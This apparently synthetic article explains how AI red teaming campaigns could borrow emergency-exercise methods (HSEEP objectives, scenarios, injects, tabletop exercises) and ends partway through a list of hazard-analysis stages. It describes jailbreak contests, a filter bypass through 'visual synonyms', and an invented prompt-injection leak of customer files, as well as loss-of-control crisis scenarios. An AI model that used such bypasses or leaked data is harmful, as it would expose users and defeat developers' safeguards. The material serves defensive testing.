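# Designing AI red teaming exercises with emergency preparedness methods

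## What AI red teaming and emergency exercises each test

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. People or other AI systems act as attackers and try to make the system fail or provide help that its developer means to withhold. Developers do this before they release a model, and governments and outside firms do it as well. In an emergency exercise, the people who would respond to a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack rehearse their response to an invented one, while observers note where the plans work and where they fail.

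Emergency managers in the United States share a written method for planning exercises, running them and acting on the findings, but AI red teamers have no method as widely shared. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes the field as lacking a coherent theoretical foundation, and practitioners still disagree about what the field includes.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in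 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, included red teaming among the computer security practices that AI researchers should consider adopting.

### How a red teaming campaign runs

A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, defined AI red teaming as organized testing to find an AI system's weak points, often in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote that definition in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* and describe how OpenAI organizes testing by outside experts.

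A red teaming campaign of this kind has four steps. First, staff decide which risks to test and whom to invite, based on open questions about the model and a threat model, which is a description of who might misuse the system and how. They might bring in a chemist for one model and a specialist in election disinformation for another. Second, they choose which version the testers will get. A version without safeguards can show early on what the model can do, but it reveals little about the safety of the finished product. Testing the finished product shows how safe it is, but only once the public is using it. Third, staff give the testers an interface and written instructions. Finally, they sort the results and turn some of them into automated tests that they can run on later models.

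Each tester keeps a record, usually in a set format, of the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a severity rating and how the tester arrived at that rating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the developer's report on its tests of the new model, describes a test of how hard it was to get past the automated filters that block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote attack tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the filters and not to a lack of skill. It then invited people to find jailbreaks, meaning ways around the safeguards.

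A public contest with prizes drew about 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. One outside firm spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. Another needed five days to adapt a jailbreak it already had to the version of the filters used at launch. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed a few hours to get answers to single questions and about two more days to make partial progress on longer tasks.

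The contest produced few successes partly because of its rules. Participants could not automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and in the public part they attacked an older model with very similar filters. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for the previous model with its default safeguards.

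Other public contests also have many people attack fixed targets. In one, participants attacked 13 leading models, and the US standards agency NIST helped analyze the data.

### The family of exercises

The main American doctrine for emergency exercises is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains and, according to its website, last revised in February 2020. It defines an exercise as an event or activity, carried out through discussion or action, that develops, assesses or validates plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. The program is still in use. In June 2026, FEMA proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to keep collecting its standard forms for exercise results and plans, which certain federal grants require. The agency expects 471 responses from 253 state, local and tribal bodies.

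HSEEP has seven types of exercise. Four are discussions, and in the other three participants carry out some part of the response. The right-hand column below follows one invented case, in which an AI developer prepares for the possibility that a stranger will publish a way around its safeguards.

| Type | What happens | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Presenters explain a plan or policy, with little discussion | Staff hear how the company's plan for a broken safeguard works |
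| Workshop | A group produces something, such as a plan or an agreement | Security, policy and press staff write that plan |
| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator presents a scenario and players discuss what they would do | Managers talk through the first day after the jailbreak appears online |
| Game | Players make decisions under set rules and see the consequences | One team plays the attackers and another the company, and each move changes the other side's options |
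| Drill | One organization practices a single function against a set standard | The engineer on call switches the model to a stricter filter |
| Functional exercise | Staff manage the response in real time, but usually only simulate moving people and equipment | The incident team handles a stream of scripted reports from invented customers and journalists |
| Full-scale exercise | Several organizations respond in real time with real people and equipment | The developer, a cloud company and a government institute cut off access to a test copy of the model |

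The most important division in the table is between the game and the drill. A tabletop exercise tests what people say they would do, so it can show that two managers each believe the other has the authority to withdraw a model. The company needs at least a drill to discover that the switch for withdrawing the model doesn't work, because nobody touches the switch in a tabletop exercise. HSEEP recommends a series of exercises that grows more complex over several years, but it doesn't require the types to follow a strict order.

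A red teaming campaign doesn't fit neatly into any one type of emergency exercise. It has opposing sides, as many games do, and a narrow focus, like a drill, but it tests a piece of software.

### The exercise cycle

Every HSEEP exercise is part of a five-phase cycle. In the program management phase, senior leaders set multi-year priorities based on known risks, past exercises and real incidents. A planning workshop then turns those priorities into a schedule, with the aim of connecting each exercise to the others.

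In the next phase, design and development, a planning team sets the purpose and scope, writes objectives that state what the exercise must test in terms an observer can check, and builds a scenario to fit them. The exercise itself takes place in the conduct phase. If it involves people carrying out the response, it has a declared start and end, and the players hold a hotwash immediately afterwards, which is a short discussion of what went well and badly.

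Evaluation compares what the players did with the objectives and records the result in an after-action report. The work starts when the planning team first discusses objectives, because evaluators need to know what to look for. Improvement planning then turns the report's findings into corrective actions, and someone tracks each action until it is complete. The results help set the next round of priorities.

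The four steps that Ahmad and colleagues describe cover the design and conduct stages of this cycle and much of the evaluation stage. The steps don't include a multi-year program or a list of repairs with a person responsible for each. Ahmad and colleagues recognize part of this gap, concluding that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and practices that make someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

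### A model or an organization

AI red teaming and emergency exercises differ mainly in what they test. Most AI red teaming tests a model and the filters around it, while an emergency exercise tests people, their plans and their organizations.

For example, in the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic promises to quickly update its defenses if anyone publishes a jailbreak that unlocks most tasks at once. The robustness tests in the same document measure how hard such a jailbreak is to find, not whether the company would keep that promise. That depends on who sees the first report, who has the authority to act on a weekend, and how long a new filter takes to reach users. A developer could run another 100,000 attacks on the model without learning any of this, but a functional exercise lasting an afternoon might reveal a good deal of it.

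Red teamers test a model, whereas the players in an emergency exercise are themselves being tested, and this difference affects the method. Testers can reset a model, attack it thousands of times under the same conditions, and report a success rate. A team that has played a scenario knows how it ends, so a second run measures something different, and organizers rarely get enough runs for a meaningful percentage. Exercise evaluators therefore rely on trained observation and on objectives set in advance.

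### The dispute over scope

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should examine the organization as well as the model, as red teaming used to. On their account, it began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone committed to it. With generative AI, it has narrowed to a search for flaws in models that companies have already built, long after the decisions that caused many of those flaws.

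One proposal divides AI red teaming into two levels. Micro-level red teaming attacks the model, much as companies do now. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At maintenance, it would look at incident response, because procedures written for ordinary computer failures may not suit a failure that takes a specialist to diagnose. Emergency exercises already test something very similar.

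In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) take a narrower view. They define the practice as third-party safety and security evaluation and treat it as part of ordinary software testing, which has more than forty years of experience behind it. They argue that conventional software shares three features used to justify treating AI as a special case: it can endanger people, it must cope with unexpected conditions, and it can behave unpredictably. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The software in car brakes must handle unexpected conditions, and some bugs in conventional programs are intermittent and hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI evaluators should adapt existing methods and spare companies the cost of a parallel testing process.

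Another advantage of a narrow scope is that it gives results people can compare, like the fall from 57% to 5% above. Challenging a company's assumptions yields no such figure. But CISA's definition is narrower than current practice in that it leaves out the internal red teams that OpenAI and Anthropic both use.

The two positions are fairly close. Majumdar and colleagues cite CISA's view with approval and recommend pairing red teaming with conventional testing. They base their case for the broad view on history and systems theory, and don't compare companies that red team broadly with companies that don't. CISA makes a good argument about how to test software, but it has no bearing on whether a company's staff can handle a failure. Some evidence also suggests that the organization affects even narrow testing. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming for generative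 AI, identified resistance, inertia and mediocrity inside organizations as forces that shape the work. The most practical definition is probably a loose one: AI red teaming tests an AI system, and sometimes the organization around it. The label matters less than whether a developer knows which of the two a given event has tested.

### What counts as learning

Either kind of test is of little use if nothing changes afterwards. Organizational learning is a change in how an organization works that comes from experience and remains after the people who had it leave. Chris Argyris, who studied organizations, and Donald Schön distinguished two forms of it, single-loop and double-loop learning, which the overview *Chris Argyris* describes.

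In single-loop learning, people correct an error but leave the underlying rule or goal alone. In double-loop learning, they change the rule or goal that produced the error. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heat whenever a room falls below the set temperature. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether that temperature was right.

OpenAI's work on its image generator DALL-E is a clear example of single-loop learning. Red teamers found that they could get around the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures by using visual synonyms, which are descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released the system. The company kept its rule against explicit pictures and got better at enforcing it.

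The same paper describes a point at which double-loop learning can begin. After a campaign, staff check each finding against the company's policies. Sometimes no policy applies, and staff must decide whether to write a new one or change what they want the model to do. Adding a filter can't settle this, because they would first have to decide what the filter is for. However, the paper only describes a procedure, and a company could follow it faithfully without changing its policies.

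Emergency managers also distinguish between a lesson identified and a lesson learned. A lesson is identified when someone records the problem. It is learned only when practice has changed and a test has shown that the change works. Majumdar and colleagues ask for much the same in AI red teaming, which they consider only a performance unless organizations track the issues they find, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems.

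Checking that a flaw in a model has been fixed is fairly easy. OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked. A change in how people act is harder to confirm. If a company rewrites its rule on who may withdraw a model, rerunning stored prompts won't show whether staff follow the new rule when a problem arises at night. Staff have to face the situation again, in another exercise or a real emergency.

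## Setting the aim, the objectives and the type of exercise

A second exercise can show that a fix worked only if the first one set a standard for comparison. Emergency planners choose that standard before they write a scenario. They start with the dangers that most concern their leaders and work down to a short list of actions an observer can watch for.

### From priorities to tasks

In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, senior leaders first set multi-year priorities, which also reflect outside requirements such as regulations and grant conditions. The team planning an exercise picks one or more of these priorities and writes objectives for them.

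The team then matches each objective to a capability, which is the means of carrying out a function, such as warning the public, to a set level. Because a capability like this could mean many things, the organization gives it a target with three parts: a critical task (a specific action), an impact (the size of the job) and a timeframe (the time limit). HSEEP's model target, which leaves the numbers blank, requires responders to assess, contain and begin to clean up hazardous material at a certain number of sites within a certain time of an incident. The size matters as much as the time, since a crew that can handle one spill in two hours may be unable to handle three in the same time.

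Finally, the team lists the critical tasks that staff must complete to reach the target. The team takes these tasks from the organization's plans and procedures or from professional standards, and adds them to the exercise evaluation guide, the form that evaluators fill in. The table below shows these steps for two cases. Both are invented, except for the city's 15-minute alert, which comes from HSEEP.

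| Step | A city near a chemical plant | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Chemical accidents | Misuse of a released model |
| Objective | Show that staff can send a public alert within 15 minutes of the first report | Show that staff can switch off a compromised feature within two hours of a confirmed report |
| Capability | Public warning | Control over released models |
| Capability target | Within 15 minutes, alert 40,000 residents | Within two hours, switch off the feature on all four cloud services that offer it |
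| Critical tasks | Receive the report, write the message, send it | Confirm the report, get approval, switch off the feature, check that it is off |

When staff miss a task, evaluators can trace the failure to the priority it affects. The organization can also compare results from year to year, even if the scenarios differ, as long as it keeps the same targets.

### The SMART test

HSEEP recommends that every objective be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (SMART). In its example, the staff of "Central City" must show that they can receive, develop and send a public alert about a hazardous material spill. They must use the city's notification system, finish within 15 minutes of the first notification, and follow the communications annex of the city's emergency plan.

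This objective is specific because it names the staff, the system and the kind of emergency. An evaluator can measure it by recording two clock times, and it has a deadline. The planning team has to judge whether it is relevant, which depends on the leaders' priorities, and whether the city can achieve it, which depends on staffing and equipment.

The example also has a weakness, because an alert sent to the wrong neighborhood after 14 minutes would still meet the deadline. Only the annex can rule that out, so the objective depends on the quality of the plan.

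HSEEP sets no maximum number of objectives and asks only for a reasonable number, although research on exercises favors a single primary aim.

### How the purpose decides the type

The type of exercise depends largely on its purpose. If leaders want to review a new plan, HSEEP suggests a discussion. If they want to know whether staff can carry out the plan, it suggests an exercise in which staff act on it. A drill needs clear procedures to test, so a company with no plan for withdrawing a model should start with a workshop to write one.

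Planners who choose the type first can end up with an objective they can't test. A tabletop exercise, for example, couldn't show whether staff can meet the two-hour limit in the table.

Past after-action reports inform the leaders' priorities and the purpose and objectives of the exercise. They show which fixes still need testing and which problems the organization already knows about. HSEEP advises fixing known problems before exercising the capability again. For example, if a drill reveals that only one engineer has permission to change a model's filters, the company should give others permission and then run the drill with that engineer absent, because repeating the drill without the fix would only reveal the same problem.

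In a 2026 Federal Register notice, FEMA estimates that agencies will spend 14,458 hours a year on this record-keeping, or about 31 hours per response. The estimate covers after-action reports, multi-year plans and requests for exercise support.

### How AI red teams set their aims

AI red teams have often started with much looser aims. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some had a specific goal, such as investigating risks to national security, but more often testers looked for "harmful" behavior in general.

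A broad aim didn't always lead to the wide variety of attacks that organizers hoped for. Some testers with little time kept returning to one area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a set of questions for organizers, several of which concern the aim:

- **The artifact.** Which version of the model will the team test, with which safeguards, and at what stage of its development or release?
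- **The threat model.** Should the team illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a broad range, or assess one in particular? If it will assess one, why that one, and how much risk is acceptable?
- **The success criteria.** What will organizers compare the results with, and could someone else reproduce the activity?

These questions check much of what the SMART test checks. They also cover whether the testing has a time limit and who will fix the problems it finds, but not when the fixes are due.

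More recent guidance asks for similar detail. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends rules of engagement and a policy for deciding which outputs count as violations. For AI agents, which can use tools and take actions, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the attacker's capabilities and tools, and what counts as success, such as a data leak or the unauthorized use of a tool. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents the common scheme that Microsoft's red team uses to describe threats. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, a partnership of two standards bodies, listed a project to develop an international technical specification on AI red teaming, whose scope includes identifying risks and objectives.

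There is less evidence that teams follow such advice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the host organization agree on goals, scope and a threat model. Some teams may have done this planning without reporting it, so the comparison is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of poor planning.

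Leaders can also undermine a clear aim. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China. One outside tester described a team that had produced fake reports of weather disasters. The client's leaders first thought the material might work as social media promotion, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. According to the tester, they wanted the defenders to win. This is a single account, but HSEEP is open to the same problem because its chain begins with senior leaders, and even a well-written objective is of little use if they don't want to know the answer.

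### Does a precise aim find more?

A more precise aim doesn't always lead testers to more failures. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming and found that the instructions varied widely. The researchers then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions, which combined five real templates, three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. The attacker made 22,500 attempts against five models, and 20,812 of these attempts gave usable results.

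Averaged across types of harm, the broadest instructions succeeded in 18.3% of attempts, the middle level in 16.1% and the most specific in 17.3%. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, in 22.7% of attempts.

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage is largely a design decision. If testers find few failures of a given kind, their instructions may be part of the reason.

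Evaluators need a definition of the harm to judge the results, but including one in the attackers' instructions may make attacks less successful. Attackers given a definition succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the others. Red team organizers could give the detailed criteria to the judges and a shorter brief to the testers, as in HSEEP, where evaluators have a guide that isn't among the players' documents. The evidence for this is modest, because the definitions came with particular templates and another feature of those templates could explain the gap. The attackers were also AI systems, and people may respond to instructions differently.

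### Rewriting "find harmful outputs"

"Find harmful outputs" is a poor objective because almost any result satisfies it. A single rude reply would count as a success. If the testers found nothing, nobody could tell whether the model was safe or the testers had barely tried.

Suppose the system is a shopping assistant with access to customer records. A better objective would be:

> Over two working days, determine whether ten testers with ordinary customer accounts can get the release version of the assistant, with its filters on, to reveal another customer's address. The testers must log at least 300 attempts covering at least six kinds of attack. A leak counts only if a second tester can reproduce it in a new conversation.

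An observer can check each part of this against the accounts, the software version and the log. The testers meet the objective by answering the question, whether or not the assistant leaks an address. The company needs a separate pass mark for the assistant, such as no reproducible leaks, but in the Central City example the objective and the pass mark are the same because the exercise tests the staff themselves.

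Setting a minimum number of attempts makes a result of zero successes easier to interpret. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no successes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But real attackers learn from each failure and share what works, so their attempts aren't independent. The calculation also doesn't apply to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

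### Deriving capabilities from scenarios

Planners need to know which capabilities matter before they can write a good objective. Cities have long experience of floods and chemical spills, but governments have had few AI emergencies to learn from.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to identify the capabilities needed in a crisis without first predicting which crisis will occur. They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. They also point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it didn't account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

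The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the team chooses three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three features give eight combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, it takes the most severe.

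The team wants varied scenarios rather than the most likely ones. Too little variety skewed an older US list of capabilities, which drew on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them involving terrorism. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, although the full matrix in the paper has 28.

Next, the team lists capabilities by pairing a function with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. The list has 65 such pairs. Raters then ask three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

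- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also give it two scores from 1 to 3, one for effectiveness and one for the costs and harm of using it.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets a point for each scenario in which it is needed and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm. A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability scores 3 for effectiveness, meaning it would change the course of the crisis.

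So far, the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions could do more in the last two. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked only one might fail.

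Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But mobilizing institutions met the stricter rule in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system, the highest share of any capability.

Mengesha and colleagues present these figures as an illustration. The figures are too limited to guide spending because the researchers rated the capabilities themselves and most of the list is still unrated. The method is more useful than the results because it fills in a step near the top of HSEEP's chain, from a broad priority to the capabilities it requires.

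"Contain deployment" doesn't specify a scale or time limit, so an exercise team would have to add them, for instance by requiring staff to cut off one model at three cloud companies within four hours. The ratings also describe only what governments need. Exercises are one way to find out what they have.

HSEEP planners write the scenario after the objectives, while this method starts with scenarios. The two approaches are compatible because the scenarios in the library help a government decide which capabilities to build, and the scenario in an exercise then gives staff a reason to use one of those capabilities.

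### Known plans and unknown failures

The main objection to using this method for AI red teaming is that an exercise checks performance against a known plan, while red teamers look for failures that nobody has thought of, so planners can't write targets for them. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, red teamers usually aim for coverage, a complete view of the ways a system could cause harm. HSEEP's chain of targets and tasks also looks rather like an audit. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues cites an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", since treating it as one may discourage people from sharing what they know about weaknesses.

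Exercises can reveal more than the objection implies. HSEEP's games allow "what if" questions, and a tabletop exercise can end with recommended changes to the plan. But planners invent the threat, so most surprises concern how people respond to it.

A better approach is to split the work into two phases with separate objectives. In the discovery phase, testers explore freely and can abandon a line of attack when they see a more promising one. The objectives for this phase specify how long the search lasts, what expertise and access the testers have, and who reviews the findings. In the response phase, organizers take one of those findings, build a script around it and test whether staff can handle it within a set time.

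Outsiders can judge whether a discovery phase has a serious plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on open-ended red teaming for unknown risks, and one developer received 7%. Its framework mentioned expert testers and adversarial testing but gave little detail about the method or the expertise required. The assessment recommends that developers explicitly state the purpose of this work, for example whether they are looking for new areas of risk or for changes in areas they already know.

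Discovery is hard to measure even when an exercise has separate phases. Nobody knows how many failures a model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a team has found. Testers can put in the required hours and still miss the most dangerous failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean that the risks are low, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

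The response phase has a similar limit, because staff can rehearse only failures that someone has found or imagined. A team that can switch off a leaking feature in an hour may not know how to handle a failure that switching something off won't stop. Varied scenarios help, but planners choose what to vary, and the next failure may differ in some other way.

A company must also decide how to divide its time between the two phases. Its objectives may lead it to spend too much time on response tests, because these give managers a clear pass or fail, while a month of exploration may give them nothing to report.

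## Writing the scenario and the injects

Staff can show that they would switch off a dangerous feature in time only if the exercise gives them a reason to. Planners supply that reason in the scenario, which the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* defines as a model or outline of the simulated events that drive what players discuss or do. Each event in the scenario should lead to a task that someone wants to observe.

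### What a scenario contains

An HSEEP scenario has three elements: conditions that let players show whether they can meet the objectives, technical details such as the time and the damage, and a general context or narrative.

In the previous section's example, an AI developer's staff must switch off a compromised feature on four cloud services within two hours of a confirmed report. In the scenario, the feature could let a model read customers' files, and a stranger could have posted a prompt that makes the model reveal other customers' files. To create the conditions, planners need a test copy of the model that staff can actually switch off. The technical details include when the prompt appeared and which versions of the model it works on. The context might be a holiday weekend, two days before a product launch.

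*The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, builds a scenario from a threat actor, a "state of the world" and a storyline. The threat actor should fit the attack, such as a criminal group for ransomware. The state of the world covers the days or weeks before the exercise begins, and the storyline covers what happens during it. Planners can use the state of the world to plant a clue. For example, players might read in advance that the file-reading feature has behaved oddly all week, and an alert player will remember this when the first complaint arrives.

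Ground truth is the set of detailed facts that must stay the same while planners write the exercise and controllers run it. Controllers need a written record of these facts because they play many parts. If a controller playing a journalist says the leak affects one cloud service, and another playing a customer says it affects all four, players may lose half an hour to an unplanned contradiction. Characters can still be wrong. For example, a worried customer may blame the wrong feature, as long as the controllers know which one is leaking and answer consistently when players investigate. HSEEP lists the ground truth among the documents for all participants, but a company would have to withhold anything that players are supposed to discover.

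Unlike chemical spill scenarios, AI scenarios have to allow for prompts that may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A player who tries such a prompt once might conclude that the report is false. Planners can either write a success rate into the ground truth and have a controller supply the results, or let players try the prompt on the test copy and accept that results will vary from run to run.

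### The master scenario events list

For an exercise in which people carry out the response, planners turn the story into a master scenario events list (MSEL), a timeline that controllers and evaluators work from and players don't see.

The list has three types of event. An inject is a message or event that controllers introduce on behalf of someone who isn't taking part, such as a customer. An expected action is something planners think a player will do. Controllers use a contingency inject only if a key expected action doesn't happen, to give players another chance to meet the objective.

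HSEEP recommends ten fields for each entry. The right-hand column shows an invented example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event number | 7 |
| Scenario time | Saturday, 10:20 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email |
| From | A customer (a controller plays this part) |
| To | The support engineer on call |
| Message | "Your assistant just showed me another company's contract. The prompt I used is below." |
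| Expected response | The engineer reproduces the leak and opens an incident within 15 minutes |
| Exercise objective | Switch off a compromised feature within two hours of a confirmed report |
| Notes | Accept a phone call instead of a ticket. Record when the engineer confirms the leak |

If the planners can't fill in a message's objective field, the message probably doesn't belong in the exercise, even if it is entertaining.

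The expected response gives evaluators something to look for. Zacharis and colleagues suggest including the measures of performance in this field. In their example of a simulated phishing email, evaluators measure how long someone takes to report it and check whether the report correctly identifies the sender and the malicious link.

In the list's short format, each event is one row of a spreadsheet, so controllers can scan it during play. The long format adds fuller descriptions of the expected actions and scripted lines for actors. Zacharis and colleagues also group injects into incidents, and incidents into larger events that may last the whole exercise. The leak would be one incident, and a second might start while staff are still dealing with the first.

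### From controller to player to evaluator

At 10:20, the MSEL manager, who keeps the timeline on schedule, has a controller send event 7, an email to the engineer. The controller works in the simulation cell, where staff play everyone outside the exercise. When the engineer opens the email, a nearby evaluator writes down the time.

If everything goes as planned, the engineer tries the prompt, sees a stranger's file and opens an incident at 10:31, which is event 8, an expected action. The evaluator records the time, and controllers move on to the next inject.

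If the engineer acts early, perhaps after finding the prompt on a forum at 10:05, HSEEP advises controllers and evaluators to note the time and let play continue.

An inject that gets no response is harder to handle. Suppose the engineer takes the email for a customer's mistake and goes back to other work. By 10:35 there is still no incident, so nobody will ask for approval or switch anything off, and the rest of the exercise can't happen. The MSEL manager now decides whether to use a contingency inject, such as a phone call from a second customer with the same complaint. If that fails too, a controller on site can prompt the engineer directly.

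The second call lets the rest of the exercise continue but doesn't change the engineer's result. The evaluator should record that staff missed the first report and acted only after the second. Otherwise, the company could take credit for a response that the controllers had to prompt. The times for the later tasks still count, because the engineer's mistake doesn't affect how quickly a manager gives approval.

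The two-hour limit in the objective starts when staff confirm the report, so the company could pass even if the engineer took three hours to confirm it. The 15-minute limit in event 7 fixes this. Writing the list is a good way to find such flaws, because planners have to put a time next to each action.

Zacharis and colleagues warn that too many injects, or injects that arrive too quickly, can paralyze the players. They also advise against decisions with an obvious answer. A better inject would be a message to the developer from a hospital that depends on the file-reading feature and wants it left on until Monday.

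### CISA's scenario for an AI security incident

Tabletop players discuss what they would do instead of doing it, so their scenarios look different. In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

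CISA's web page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists objectives that include identifying improvements to AI incident response plans and assessing what government and industry need in order to share information. These wouldn't pass the SMART test, since almost any suggestion would count as an improvement. They make more sense for a group that was still helping to write a shared plan and had no agreed procedure to test.

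CISA published the scenario afterwards. The document has three modules, each with its own injects, discussion questions and desired discussion outcomes, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, the body through which American water utilities share security information.

The desired outcome does the job that the expected action does in an MSEL. Evaluators compare what the group concluded with what the planners hoped it would settle. An AI developer could use the same format for the leaking feature, as in this invented example:

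| Module | Inject | Discussion question | Desired outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher emails proof of the leak | Who decides whether this is a security incident? | The group names one person and a deputy |
| Containment | A cloud company wants a signed request before it switches off the feature | Who can sign on a Saturday? | The group finds the relevant contract clause or records that there isn't one |
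| Disclosure | A government agency asks for a copy of the prompt | What can the company share, and with whom? | Legal and security staff agree on what to send in the first hour |

These outcomes describe decisions the group must make and leave the answers open. If the first one read "the group agrees that the head of security decides", a facilitator might steer the players toward it, and the evaluators would learn little about what the players believed beforehand.

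### The FlowGPT scenario

A scenario for government leaders has to test judgment more than procedure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each one 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a two-turn crisis.

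In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The second turn introduced a competing model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

The second turn took away the players' main source of influence. A government can put pressure on a developer that depends on public money, and the developer can block accounts or add filters. None of this stops a criminal who has already downloaded a different model. By changing the kind of model, the planners tested whether the officials had any other plan, whereas more attacks alone would have tested their first plan under greater strain.

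Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They struggled over whether to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that the state had treated as a strategic asset. They couldn't judge how dangerous the model was, because they had only the developer's own risk assessments. They also couldn't decide which critical systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more broadly, possibly even with adversaries.

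Shamir and colleagues report that the same issues dominated all three sessions, so the problems probably aren't specific to one country. But some of them came from the script: the planners made the government the developer's sponsor, so every group had to face that conflict of interest. The officials' lack of a crisis threshold is more informative, because nothing in the script prevented them from arriving with one.

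That finding could also become the objective of a later exercise. Once a government has agreed on a threshold, planners could give officials a set of incident reports and 30 minutes to decide whether the reports meet it.

### Where scenarios come from

Past incidents are the simplest source of scenarios. Players can't dismiss the story as implausible, and the records supply realistic timings, although they cover only what has already gone wrong. Zacharis and colleagues recommend starting with the most common threats to the organization's sector, which their agency reports on each year. An AI developer can also use a jailbreak that its red team found and its engineers have since fixed.

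Hazard analysis can suggest failures that haven't happened yet. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries. It treats an accident as a failure to control a process, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

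1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets.
3. Ask how each control action could become unsafe.
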